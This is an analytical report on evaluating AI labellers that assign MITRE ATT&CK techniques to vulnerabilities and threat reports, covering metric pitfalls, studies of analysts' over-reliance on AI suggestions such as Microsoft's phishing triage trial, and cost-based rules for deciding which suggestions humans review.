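The classifier's recall@5, averaged over the CVEs in the test set, was 0.673, so a five-item shortlist held about two thirds of the experts' labels on average. Similarity ranking scored 0.322 on the same test. But the classifier's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each technique, was 0.177.

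A simplified example shows how a classifier can have high recall@5 but low macro-F1. Suppose 100 CVEs have one reference label each. Two common techniques account for 40 labels each, and eight rare techniques share the other 20. The classifier always puts the common techniques in its top five when they apply, but never does so for the rare ones. Its recall@5 is 80%. If its F1 is 0.9 for each common technique and 0 for each rare one, its macro-F1 is (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.18.

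Recall@5 counts the top five suggestions whatever their scores, while CIRCL's macro-F1 counts only those scoring above 0.5. A correct suggestion of a rare technique, ranked fifth with a score of 0.3, therefore raises recall@5 but not macro-F1.

An analyst who labels ordinary server vulnerabilities could find such a shortlist quite useful. But it would be a poor way to find out whether a vulnerability enables an unusual technique, and the analyst would see no warning of this on the screen.

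CVE-2021-44077 is a good example. It allows an attacker to run code on a server with Zoho's ManageEngine ServiceDesk Plus, a help-desk program, without logging in. It was in the test set, so the classifier had not trained on it. These were the top five suggestions:

| Rank | Technique | Score | Among the experts' labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1133, External Remote Services | 0.72 | No |
| 2 | T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application | 0.72 | Yes |
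| 3 | T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter | 0.70 | No |
| 4 | T1005, Data from Local System | 0.63 | No |
| 5 | T1505, Server Software Component | 0.58 | Yes |

The two matches are important because T1190 covers how the attacker gets in and T1505 covers the web shell, a hidden page that lets the attacker return. The top suggestion, T1133, is less convincing because it mainly covers remote-access services such as VPNs, but it has the same score as T1190.

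The other two may not be real errors. An attacker who can run code on a server may well use a command interpreter or collect local files, and the experts never claimed to have listed every possible technique. An analyst could reasonably accept T1059, although the test counts it as wrong.

The experts gave this CVE 12 labels, but only six are among the classifier's 57 techniques. Two of those six are in the top five, so recall@5 is 2 / 6 = 33%. If all 12 labels counted, recall@5 would be 17%. The classifier ranked OS Credential Dumping eighth, Account Discovery fifteenth, and Create Account, which had five training examples, eighteenth. An analyst who saw only the top five would not see these three techniques.

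More expert labels would probably improve the classifier. With 243 training CVEs, it had a recall@5 of 0.556 and a macro-F1 of 0.114. Both scores rose steadily as CIRCL increased the training set to 972 CVEs, and they were still rising at that size.

### How tests mislead

CIRCL also documented several problems with its own tests, including the size of the test set. A language model's labels had a micro-F1 of 0.465 against the experts' labels on 30 CVEs, but only 0.392 on the full 121. That was slightly worse than CIRCL's classifier, which scored 0.407 on the full set, but a team that had stopped at 30 CVEs would have thought the language model was clearly better.

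This kind of error is easy to estimate for a simple share, such as how often the right technique is in the top five. If the true share is p and the test has n items, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). At p = 0.45, the margin is 18 percentage points for 30 items, 9 for 121 and 5 for 400. F1 doesn't follow the formula exactly, but these margins are a reasonable guide.

Choosing a model on the test data is harder to notice. CIRCL's training program saved 40 versions of the classifier, one after each pass through the training data. It originally kept the version with the best macro-F1 on the test set and reported that version's scores. Recall@5 typically varied between 0.62 and 0.70 from one version to another, so the chosen version scored well partly by luck.

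Three runs with identical settings produced recall@5 scores of 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. Differences of that size made one change to the training data look like an improvement, but the gain disappeared when CIRCL repeated the experiment. CIRCL now selects the version using a separate part of the training data and uses the test set only once. The 0.673 figure comes from this corrected method.

The same thing can happen with a threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *CTI2TTP* reports that raising the pipeline's threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 would have increased F1 from 61.6% to 70.9%. This is a clue about what went wrong, but 70.9% isn't a fair test score, because the thresholds were tried on the same reports used for the test.

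A third problem is that the answers can leak to the model being tested. The command that launches an Atomic Red Team test can contain the technique's identifier, so Lupinacci and colleagues masked the identifiers before showing the commands to a model. They could not rule out that the models had seen the public tests during training. Models may also have seen published threat reports during training, especially those that MITRE's pages cite. Some reports also end with a table of ATT&CK identifiers, which a labeller could copy.

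If a team trains its own classifier and splits the sentences at random, sentences from one report will end up in both the training and test sets. This leak can let the classifier score well by recognising the name of a group or malware family. Splitting by report avoids this.

Dropping rare labels can make a labeller look better than it is, or even reverse a comparison. In one version of its experiment on training size, CIRCL tested each classifier only on techniques with enough examples in that classifier's own training data. The classifier trained on 243 CVEs had a macro-F1 of 0.282, higher than the one trained on four times as much data. When CIRCL tested both on the same list of techniques, the 243-CVE classifier fell to 0.114, which showed that it had scored higher only because its test was easier.

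Some tests also leave out the cases where the labeller gave no usable answer. Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 120B a fuller record of each attack. The model's top five suggestions included the right technique 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.6% with the condensed record. But the fuller record was too long for the model in almost half of the cases, and the 69.3% excludes them. Over all cases, the success rate was about 35%. The team reported the missing answers and chose the condensed record, but a reader who saw only the 69.3% would have chosen the wrong record.

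Finally, a test on separate sentences can't replace a test on whole reports. In the njRAT report, the malware contacts an internet address over port 1177. This supports T1571, Non-Standard Port, only if the reader knows from elsewhere in the report that the attackers control the malware through that connection. A labeller given one sentence at a time lacks this context, while one given the entire report may miss the mention of the port.

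Scores also change when they are calculated by report instead of by sentence. If a report mentions a technique in five sentences and the labeller catches one, its recall for that technique is 20% by sentence but 100% by report. False labels look worse by report because they add up. The cleaned TRAM reports in *CTI2TTP* average 98 sentences, so a labeller that adds one wrong label every 20 sentences would add about five to the average report, which could be a third or more of everything the analyst has to review.

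### A minimum local test

Teams cannot tell from published scores how a labeller will do on their own material. The following test is small enough for most teams to run before adopting one. The sample sizes are a judgement based on the margins above, not an established standard.

1. Collect at least 100 short items, such as CVEs or alerts, or about 50 whole reports. They should come from the sources the team really uses and, where possible, postdate the model's training. Include some items that describe no technique and some reports with long sections of defensive advice. Remove any ATT&CK identifiers from the text.
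2. Have two people label everything under the team's written rules before anyone sees the labeller's output.
3. Use a separate set of 20 or so items to choose the prompt, threshold and number of suggestions. Then fix these settings, along with the versions of the model and ATT&CK, and run the main test.
4. Run a cheap alternative, such as similarity ranking, on the same items. If the labeller is a language model, run it three times to see how much its answers vary.
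5. Calculate precision and recall, and recall@k for the number of suggestions that analysts will see. Count empty or unreadable answers as misses, and include reference labels that the labeller is unable to propose.
6. Pick the techniques that matter most to the organisation and find at least ten examples of each, adding extra items if necessary. Report these as counts, because a percentage based on ten examples looks more precise than it is.

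Even 50 reports leave a fair amount of uncertainty. On one subset of that size, the *CTI2TTP* pipeline averaged 81.9%, more than five points below its score on all 150. When two labellers are close, it helps to compare them only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. If labeller A alone was right on 15 CVEs and labeller B alone on 5, A is probably better, since two equally good labellers would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. A split of 11 to 9 is no reason to prefer either.

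The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, and can set different standards for different techniques. Suppose a labeller easily beats similarity ranking overall but finds only 3 of 10 examples of Masquerading. The team could still adopt it for the shortlist, as long as analysts keep searching for Masquerading themselves.

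## How analysts respond to right and wrong suggestions

A local test measures the labeller alone. In most workflows a person then reviews its suggestions, so the final labels also depend on whether that person accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. To measure this, experimenters have to give reviewers some suggestions they know are wrong, and compare the reviewers with people who work without suggestions. Very few security studies have done both, and the best of them tested verdicts on emails, not technique labels.

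### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies let employees report suspicious emails with a button. Somebody in the SOC then decides whether each one is really an attack, and most are not. Microsoft sells an AI agent that gives a verdict on each email, malicious or not malicious, with a short explanation. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts work with it. The trial used 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, randomly assigned to three groups:

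- The Control group (52 people) saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59) had the same order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted the emails.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found that 11 of the 93 were attacks. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a real attack, reversed the verdict and attached an explanation written for a similar but harmless email. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

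Every queue had five attacks and 20 harmless emails. One attack had a false "not malicious" verdict, one harmless email had a false "malicious" verdict, and the other verdicts were correct. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the actual rates in the queue.

The Control group judged the same kinds of email without the verdicts, which gives a baseline for each:

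| Email | Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Correct | Caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Attack | False "not malicious" | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Correct | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | False "malicious" | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

The false "not malicious" verdicts had a large effect. Each analyst had only one, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the Control group. With samples of this size, the 95% range for the 29-point difference runs from about 12 to 46 points, so the effect is real but its exact size is uncertain.

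The agent's false "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to how often analysts raised false alarms. Bono may be right to conclude that the analysts were not rubber-stamping these verdicts, but the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect, because the range for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points fewer false alarms to 25 more. The harmless emails that the agent called malicious were also unusually suspicious. The Control group raised false alarms on 48% of them, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails.

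Bono also found that the Aware group spent 53% longer on each attack than the Control group, 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but only minutes fit the totals.) The extra time could mean that a "malicious" verdict prompts people to investigate. It could also mean that people are slower at the start of an unfamiliar task, since most of the attacks were among the Aware group's first five emails.

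The order of the emails also makes the 46% figure harder to interpret. In the Aware group's queue, the attack with the false verdict came after all the other attacks, somewhere among 19 harmless emails. An analyst who has just cleared ten emails in a row may expect the next one to be harmless, whatever the agent's verdict. Bono doesn't report the miss rate for the Blind group, which saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts. That rate would show how much of the effect came from the order alone.

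Some of the extra misses may also have been reasonable decisions. An analyst who has heard that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts are correct and finds only weak signs of an attack has good reason to accept the verdict. The trial can't show how many of the 26 analysts ignored strong evidence against the verdict.

The productivity results are for a different arrangement, in which Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges not malicious and analysts see only the ones it flags. Bono calculated these results by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. With this arrangement, the Aware group would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group, and F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.93, a 77% increase.

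Those figures are for an agent that makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 emails. If the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally, F1 would be 0.77. If attacks also made up 20% of the emails, the gain in attacks found per minute would fall to 3.1 times. Recall would be 0.70, against 0.79 for the Control group, although the difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience.

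Bono compared the Aware and Blind groups and attributed 83% of the productivity gain to the sorted queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The sorted queue left out emails judged harmless. About 88% of the reported emails were harmless, and analysts who never open them will find attacks much faster, whether or not they also see verdicts and explanations.

### Is it worth reviewing "not malicious" verdicts?

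Bono argues that analysts gain little by reviewing emails that the agent has judged not malicious, because they will probably agree with it anyway. To test this with the trial's own figures, suppose the agent gives 1,000 "not malicious" verdicts and 50 are wrong, the 5% error rate that Bono gave the Aware group.

| Who reviews the 1,000 emails | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
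| Nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 27 | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts at the Control group's rates | 42 | 8 | 333 |

Analysts who see the verdict (the Aware group) catch 54% of the 50 attacks and raise false alarms on 14% of the 950 harmless emails, compared with 83% and 35% for the Control group. The Aware group would therefore miss more attacks but make fewer mistakes overall, 156 compared with 341.

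So even analysts who often defer to the agent would stop more than half of the attacks that it let through. Whether that is a "little" benefit depends on how many false alarms a team will accept to stop one attack. With the verdict on screen, analysts raise about five false alarms for each attack they stop. At the Control group's rates, they would stop another 15 attacks but raise another 200 false alarms, or about 13 for each additional attack.

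The trial's scoring gave four points for a correct answer on an attack and one for a correct answer on a harmless email. With those weights, Bono is narrowly right, because four is less than five. But a false alarm about a newsletter may waste only a few minutes, while a successful phishing email can give an attacker a working password. Many teams would accept more than five false alarms to prevent one such email from succeeding, and some would accept more than 13.

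The trade-off is probably worse in live work, because the trial's queues contained a higher share of attacks than the mail employees reported. If 11.8% of emails are attacks, as in the original 93, and the agent's precision and recall are 80%, only about 27 of every 1,000 "not malicious" verdicts will be wrong. Analysts who see the verdict would catch about 15 of those 27 attacks and raise about 136 false alarms, or nine for each attack caught. If the agent never misses an attack, reviewing these emails produces only false alarms.

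The Control group's rates may not transfer to such a queue either. One in five of the group's emails was an attack, and analysts who see only one attack in every 20 or 40 emails may become less watchful. The scoring also encouraged false alarms. With four points at stake on an attack and one on a harmless email, an analyst scores best by answering "malicious" whenever the chance of an attack is above 20%. A SOC that penalises false alarms more heavily would probably have fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

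Caution is also warranted because Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the analysts were using it for the first time. The agent had also in fact recognised the attacks that were shown with false verdicts, so they contained signs that a person could probably find too. Attacks that an agent really misses may be harder for people as well, in which case both the 46% and the 17% are too low.

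### Two other company studies

Two other studies tested AI help with longer security tasks, but neither deliberately included wrong advice. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 analysts to work with or without an AI investigation tool from the company Dropzone AI. They investigated one alert about an Amazon storage bucket and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Analysts with the tool were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate.

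Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* calls the study "commissioned by Dropzone AI". The Alliance says Dropzone is a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on the content.

The time savings are large. With the tool, the first alert took 58 minutes instead of 105 and the second took 30 instead of 78. The accuracy gain is less certain, because Dropzone's figures for the analysts without the tool conflict with those in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025):

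| Alert | With the tool | Without it (Dropzone AI) | Without it (Virtualization Review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | 97% | 68% | 86% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 81% |

Dropzone's figures give gains of 29 and 22 percentage points, which match the headline. The other set gives only 11 and 4.

The study covered investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to a passage quoted in Virtualization Review. If both findings were correct, a tool that called every alert malicious would have helped with both. The Alliance's announcement doesn't mention any case in which the tool was wrong, so the results show only how analysts perform with good advice.

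Virtualization Review also reports that the two groups were equally confident in their findings, and treats this as a sign that the tool did not cause over-reliance. But an analyst who follows wrong advice without noticing can be as confident as one who checks it.

The survey results, such as the 94% who viewed AI more positively afterwards, may also come from very few people. Every percentage Dropzone published fits a group of 17 (16 of 17 is 94%, for instance), but 94% is impossible if participants were split evenly into groups of 74. Neither organisation's announcement gives the group sizes.

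Google's study is smaller but includes real machine errors. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) asked 18 Google analysts to work with summaries of 50 past security incidents. Google paid each analyst $350. The summaries came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that is now well out of date.

The analysts first compared the model's unedited summaries with summaries colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summaries in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in 42% of the model's summaries and missing details in 35%.

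In the next part, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and edited the model's drafts of others. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%). Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Analysts may have spent most of the time reading about unfamiliar incidents.

Two further analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. This is encouraging, but Kramer and colleagues did not measure how many of the model's mistakes remained after editing, and analysts might still prefer a fluent summary that contains a false statement. The people who wrote the original summaries may also have been busier, since they wrote them during live work.

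One analyst also noted that writing the summary was a chance to step back and check that the investigation had answered every question it started with. An analyst who only edits a draft may skip that check. Similarly, proposed technique labels could let an analyst skip parts of a report that they would have to read if they were labeling it from scratch.

### From verdicts to technique labels

No published experiment seems to have measured how often analysts accept wrong technique labels. For now, any estimate has to come from verdicts or from labelling in other fields.

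The Microsoft trial suggests that a reassuring suggestion, such as "not malicious", can do more harm than an alarming one. The nearest equivalent in technique labelling is when the labeller proposes no label for a sentence.

The effect may differ in size between technique labels and verdicts on whether an email is an attack. A wrong label can be easier to detect because the analyst can compare the sentence with MITRE's definition of the technique, whereas verdicts have no similar definition to check against. But labelling mistakes may take longer to notice, since a wrong label in a database may cause no visible damage for years, whereas a missed attack can.

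The closest experiment comes from medicine. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them medical students, to label doctors' notes. They had to find each medical term and match it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard vocabulary. Like ATT&CK labelling, the task involves a large catalogue, entries with similar names and no fixed number of labels per document.

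In the first part, participants highlighted a term themselves. Some then saw ten suggested labels, while others had only a search box. The suggestions cut the median time per label from six seconds to three. Participants also seemed to learn when to distrust the list, since they searched beyond it more than 80% of the time for terms that the software normally failed on.

For one group, the researchers secretly removed the right label from some lists where the software would normally have included it. That group searched for only 73% of the affected terms and labelled 53% of them correctly. The other participants, who had either the full list or no list, labelled 76% correctly. Some people settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram, and others decided that no matching label existed.

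This could easily happen with ATT&CK. Suppose a labeller nearly always suggests T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, when it applies. If it omits T1190 for one web server vulnerability, the analyst may take the omission as evidence that T1190 is wrong and accept T1133, External Remote Services, instead. A labeller's occasional failures on common techniques may therefore mislead analysts more than its regular failures on rare ones, because analysts have learned to search for the rare ones themselves.

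In the second part, the software highlighted terms and filled in their labels before participants began. When the label was right, participants accepted it over 99% of the time. When the software highlighted the right term but gave it a wrong label, the median participant accepted 17% of those labels.

Many of the wrong suggestions that participants accepted looked right if judged only by name. Ten participants accepted "persistence" for a patient's persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance and they could see the definition with one click. ATT&CK also has a tactic called Persistence, which covers ways to keep access to a system. An analyst who judges labels by name could wrongly accept it for a report about a "persistent" attacker who only kept trying to get in.

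The pre-filled labels also made people less thorough in marking the terms that the software had left blank. Participants with the labels marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without the labels, so the 74% is uncertain, but comparing each person's two sessions also suggests this effect. On average, people who received the labels marked 12% fewer of these terms in their second session than in their first, while those who did not marked 4% more. In the exit survey, everyone who had the labels said the labels had made the remaining terms easier to find.

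In the earlier example, a labeller proposes 6 right labels and 4 wrong ones for a threat report with 12 reference labels. If the medical rates applied, an analyst would on average accept 0.7 of the 4 wrong labels and overlook 2.5 of the 6 that the labeller missed, so omissions would outnumber accepted errors by more than three to one.

The labeller might not even increase the number of right labels. With its help, the analyst would accept nearly all of its 6 right suggestions and find 3.5 of the other 6 labels, for a total of about 9.4. Participants in the medical study who worked without pre-filled labels correctly labelled 86% of the terms that the software got right. At that rate, and the 74% rate for the rest, an analyst working unaided would find about 9.6 of the 12 labels.

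These rates come from a small medical study, and the 58% and 74% include terms that people marked but then labelled wrongly. They are only an illustration of how a labeller with modest recall could save time without making the final set of labels more complete.

### How to show suggestions

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models treat the output of security tools, cites research in which asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's made them less likely to over-rely on it. For a threat report, the analyst would label the text first and then check the labeller's output for anything they missed. Levy and colleagues propose a similar process in which a second person adds the machine's suggestions.

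This gives up much of the speed that makes a labeller attractive. Levy and colleagues also propose a faster option, which is to highlight the relevant passages but leave the labels blank, so that the analyst has to think about each one. But the highlights still direct attention to some sentences and away from others, so this option would probably do more to prevent wrong labels than missing ones.

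Labelling before seeing the suggestions also keeps analysts' judgements independent of one another. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) warns that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of their labels when they have all seen the same suggestions. If two analysts both accept T1133 from the same list, their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right than if each had chosen it separately.

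Showing several candidates makes it obvious that there are alternatives, but people may not look beyond the list. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), a study outside security with 54 participants, added a "View More" button to a short list of suggested labels. People used it in 29% of tasks when the assistance was weak and in 17% when it was strong. Checking less often is sensible if the stronger assistance lists the right label more often. But the medical experiment showed that this habit leads to errors when a usually reliable list omits the right answer.

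Rejecting a wrong suggestion should take as little work as accepting it. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after flagging an error, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Many labelling tools probably have the same problem, because accepting a technique takes one click but replacing it requires a search. A button for "wrong, right label unknown" would let an analyst reject a suggestion immediately and search for the right label later.

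*Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance, and another in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A useful explanation for a technique label would therefore quote the sentence from the report beside MITRE's definition, so that the analyst can compare them in seconds. A fluent paragraph on why the label fits is harder to check, and a language model can write one for a wrong label too. In the Microsoft trial, every false verdict came with a plausible explanation, so it's impossible to tell how many of the extra misses were due to the explanation rather than the verdict.

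Confidence scores may help less than designers hope. Levy and colleagues gave one group pre-filled labels flagged as high or low confidence. The flags were informative, since 90% of the high-confidence labels were right, compared with 70% of the low-confidence ones. But the flags had no noticeable effect on how often people corrected the labels, and participants said they ignored them. Only five people had the flags, and a more prominent design might work better. Leaving low-confidence labels blank would be harder to ignore, but Levy and colleagues didn't test that.

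In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive or when the tool often displayed high confidence. Those who saw errors early tended to stay sceptical even after the tool improved.

This evidence is weak because not all participants were SOC analysts. Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some people could have seen errors early. The result on wording is more plausible, and a team can easily apply it by having the labeller write "possible match" instead of "this is T1133".

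Time pressure can make the errors worse without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, wrong advice replaced an answer that the expert had originally got right. The rate was no higher under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. (The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, so it isn't comparable with Microsoft's 46%, which is a share of the false verdicts.)

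Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of this bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to check the advice. The clinical results are therefore more relevant to a SOC than those of Beck and colleagues, although the Microsoft trial shows that professionals can also show automation bias.

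It is also hard to predict which people will resist wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than members of the public did. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors.

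Levy and colleagues found no link between participants' skill at the task and how often they accepted wrong labels. One participant accepted 58% of the wrong labels despite being more accurate than average in the first part of the study. The participant who accepted the fewest, 8%, had been less accurate than average. A SOC that assigns label review to its best analyst may therefore be choosing someone who accepts most of the wrong labels.

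## Deciding which suggestions a person reviews

Reviewing takes time, and the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed attacks and overturned correct verdicts. A team therefore has to decide which suggestions a person should review. It has five main options and can use different ones for different suggestions.

| Policy | What a person sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Every suggestion | It takes the most time, and reviewers also overturn correct suggestions |
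| Review below a confidence threshold | Suggestions with low scores | Nobody sees the confident mistakes |
| Review by consequence | Suggestions that lead to costly decisions | Somebody has to estimate the costs |
| Let the labeller abstain | Items the labeller declined to label | A labeller that almost always abstains can look safe |
| Accept automatically and audit a sample | A sample of accepted suggestions | Most individual errors stay in place |

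### When a review pays

A review pays if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

- Benefit = chance the suggestion is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × cost of the error
- Cost = review time + chance the suggestion is right × chance the reviewer overturns it × cost of overturning it

Everything has to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

Suppose an AI agent judges an email benign, and 5% of such verdicts are wrong. A review takes one minute and a false alarm wastes ten. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of the attacks it had cleared and raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless emails. If a missed attack costs C minutes, review pays when:

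0.05 × 0.54 × C > 1 + 0.95 × 0.14 × 10

0.027 × C > 2.33

C > 86

The analysts who worked without the agent caught 83% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless emails. At those rates, the extra catches save more time than the extra false alarms take only if C exceeds about 104 minutes.

Hiding the verdict can still be better than showing it. The figures of 86 and 104 compare each kind of review with no review. If both kinds of review take a minute, the extra attacks caught by hiding the verdict outweigh the extra false alarms once a missed attack does more harm than losing about 138 minutes. Many successful phishing emails probably do more harm than that.

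The result also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Even if an agent called every alert there benign, only about one verdict in 10,000 would be wrong. At the 54% and 14% rates, reviewing all those verdicts would be worthwhile only if missing a real alert did more harm than losing about 740 hours of work. A serious breach can do more harm than that, but an attack often triggers many alerts, so missing one of them may not mean missing the attack.

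Reviewers also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most methods for dividing work between a machine and an expert assume that the expert's reliability never changes. If a long queue lowered the catch rate from 54% to 40%, the break-even point in the email example would rise from 86 minutes to about 117. Adding low-value reviews to a queue can therefore make the valuable ones less effective. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for fatigue when assigning work, but only with simulated reviewers.

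### The same rule for a technique label

Nobody has published estimates of the harm from wrong technique labels, so this example uses invented ones. A review takes two minutes, and overturning a correct label wastes 20. The reviewer catches 80% of wrong labels and overturns 1% of correct ones, rates close to those Levy and colleagues found in their medical experiment. The table gives the chance of error above which a review is worthwhile.

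| Use of the label | Invented cost if it is wrong | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| A tag for searching old reports | 5 minutes | 52% |
| An entry in a shared database | 1 hour | 4.6% |
| The reason for writing a new detection rule | 8 hours | 0.6% |

Whether a person reviews a suggested label should depend on the consequences of an error. If a labeller proposes T1003.001 and has a 5% chance of being wrong, a team that only wants a search tag should accept the label without review, but somebody should check it before an engineer spends a day writing a detection rule based on it. Even rough estimates of the harm from a wrong label are enough to separate these two uses.

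A label's use can change. For example, a team might accept search tags without review and later count them to rank threats. It should then review the labels that could change the ranking, because mistakes now have more serious consequences.

The calculation covers only labels that the labeller proposed. Somebody has to read the report to find the ones it missed. In the earlier example, a labeller missed 6 of a report's 12 reference labels, and an analyst would find about 3.5 of them. If the reading took 30 minutes, each recovered label would take less than nine minutes. That is little time for a report on an attacker who targets the organisation, but probably too much to spend on every security blog post.

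### Why reviewing everything can lower detection

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) presents a model in which reviewing every alert makes a SOC detect fewer attacks. The simulated system raises an alarm for 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. A reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. The SOC acts on any alarm that nobody reviews.

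Let r be the share of alarms that a person reviews. Of the true alarms, 1 − r go straight to action and r go to the reviewer, who confirms 90% of them. Therefore:

detection = raw detection × (1 − r + r × 0.90)

Detection falls from 0.984 with no review to 0.959 when r is 0.25 and 0.885 when r is 1. The same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.90 gives the false alarm rate, which falls from 0.143 with no review to 0.007 when r is 1.

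The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks. For 10,000 events, reviewing everything would cut false alarms from about 1,400 to 70, but also detected attacks from 197 to 177. The SOC would avoid 68 false alarms for each additional attack it missed. That could be a good trade if false alarms shut down important systems, but a bad one if they only take a minute to dismiss.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some but not all alarms is best. Their equations don't support this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with r, the share reviewed, so if each error does a fixed amount of harm, total harm is lowest when analysts review either nothing or as much as possible. An intermediate share could be best if analysts started with the alarms most likely to be false, but in the model they review alarms at random.

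This is a model, and Aljumaily and colleagues chose its 90% and 5% rates themselves. No analyst reviewed an alert, and they assume that automatic action always succeeds. The model does show that a person who can only reject alarms can't increase detection. Similarly, an analyst who only accepts or rejects proposed technique labels can raise precision but not recall.

### What a confidence score means

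The cost rule requires the chance that a suggestion is wrong. A labeller's score of 0.9 means a 10% chance of error only if the labeller is calibrated, which means that about 90 of every 100 suggestions with that score are right.

Raw scores often fail this test. Training pushes a classifier's scores towards 0 or 1 on the examples it learns from, and they can stay extreme on unfamiliar material. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose among 130 ATT&CK techniques for security logs, then tested it on 178 records from log types it had not seen. Of the 70 answers that the model scored at 0.9 or higher, 26 (37%) were wrong.

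A common correction is temperature scaling. The model's raw outputs are numbers z, which a formula called softmax turns into scores that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides each z by the same number T:

score of technique k = e^(z_k / T) / sum of e^(z_j / T) over all techniques

Suppose there are only two techniques, and the labeller's outputs for them are 4 and 1. The top score is 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.82 when T is 2. The same technique still ranks first, so the labeller's accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training.

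Betthauser and colleagues measured the effect with expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts suggestions into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of suggestions that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more suggestions. Temperature scaling lowered the scores overall and cut ECE on the unfamiliar logs from 0.275 to 0.144. Only 18 answers then had a score of at least 0.9, but 6 of those (33%) were wrong, and a high score was hardly more trustworthy than before scaling.

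Low ECE doesn't make a labeller useful either. A baseline that gave every record the same list of probabilities had an ECE of just 0.017. Its scores were well calibrated on average, but they couldn't help anyone decide which records to review.

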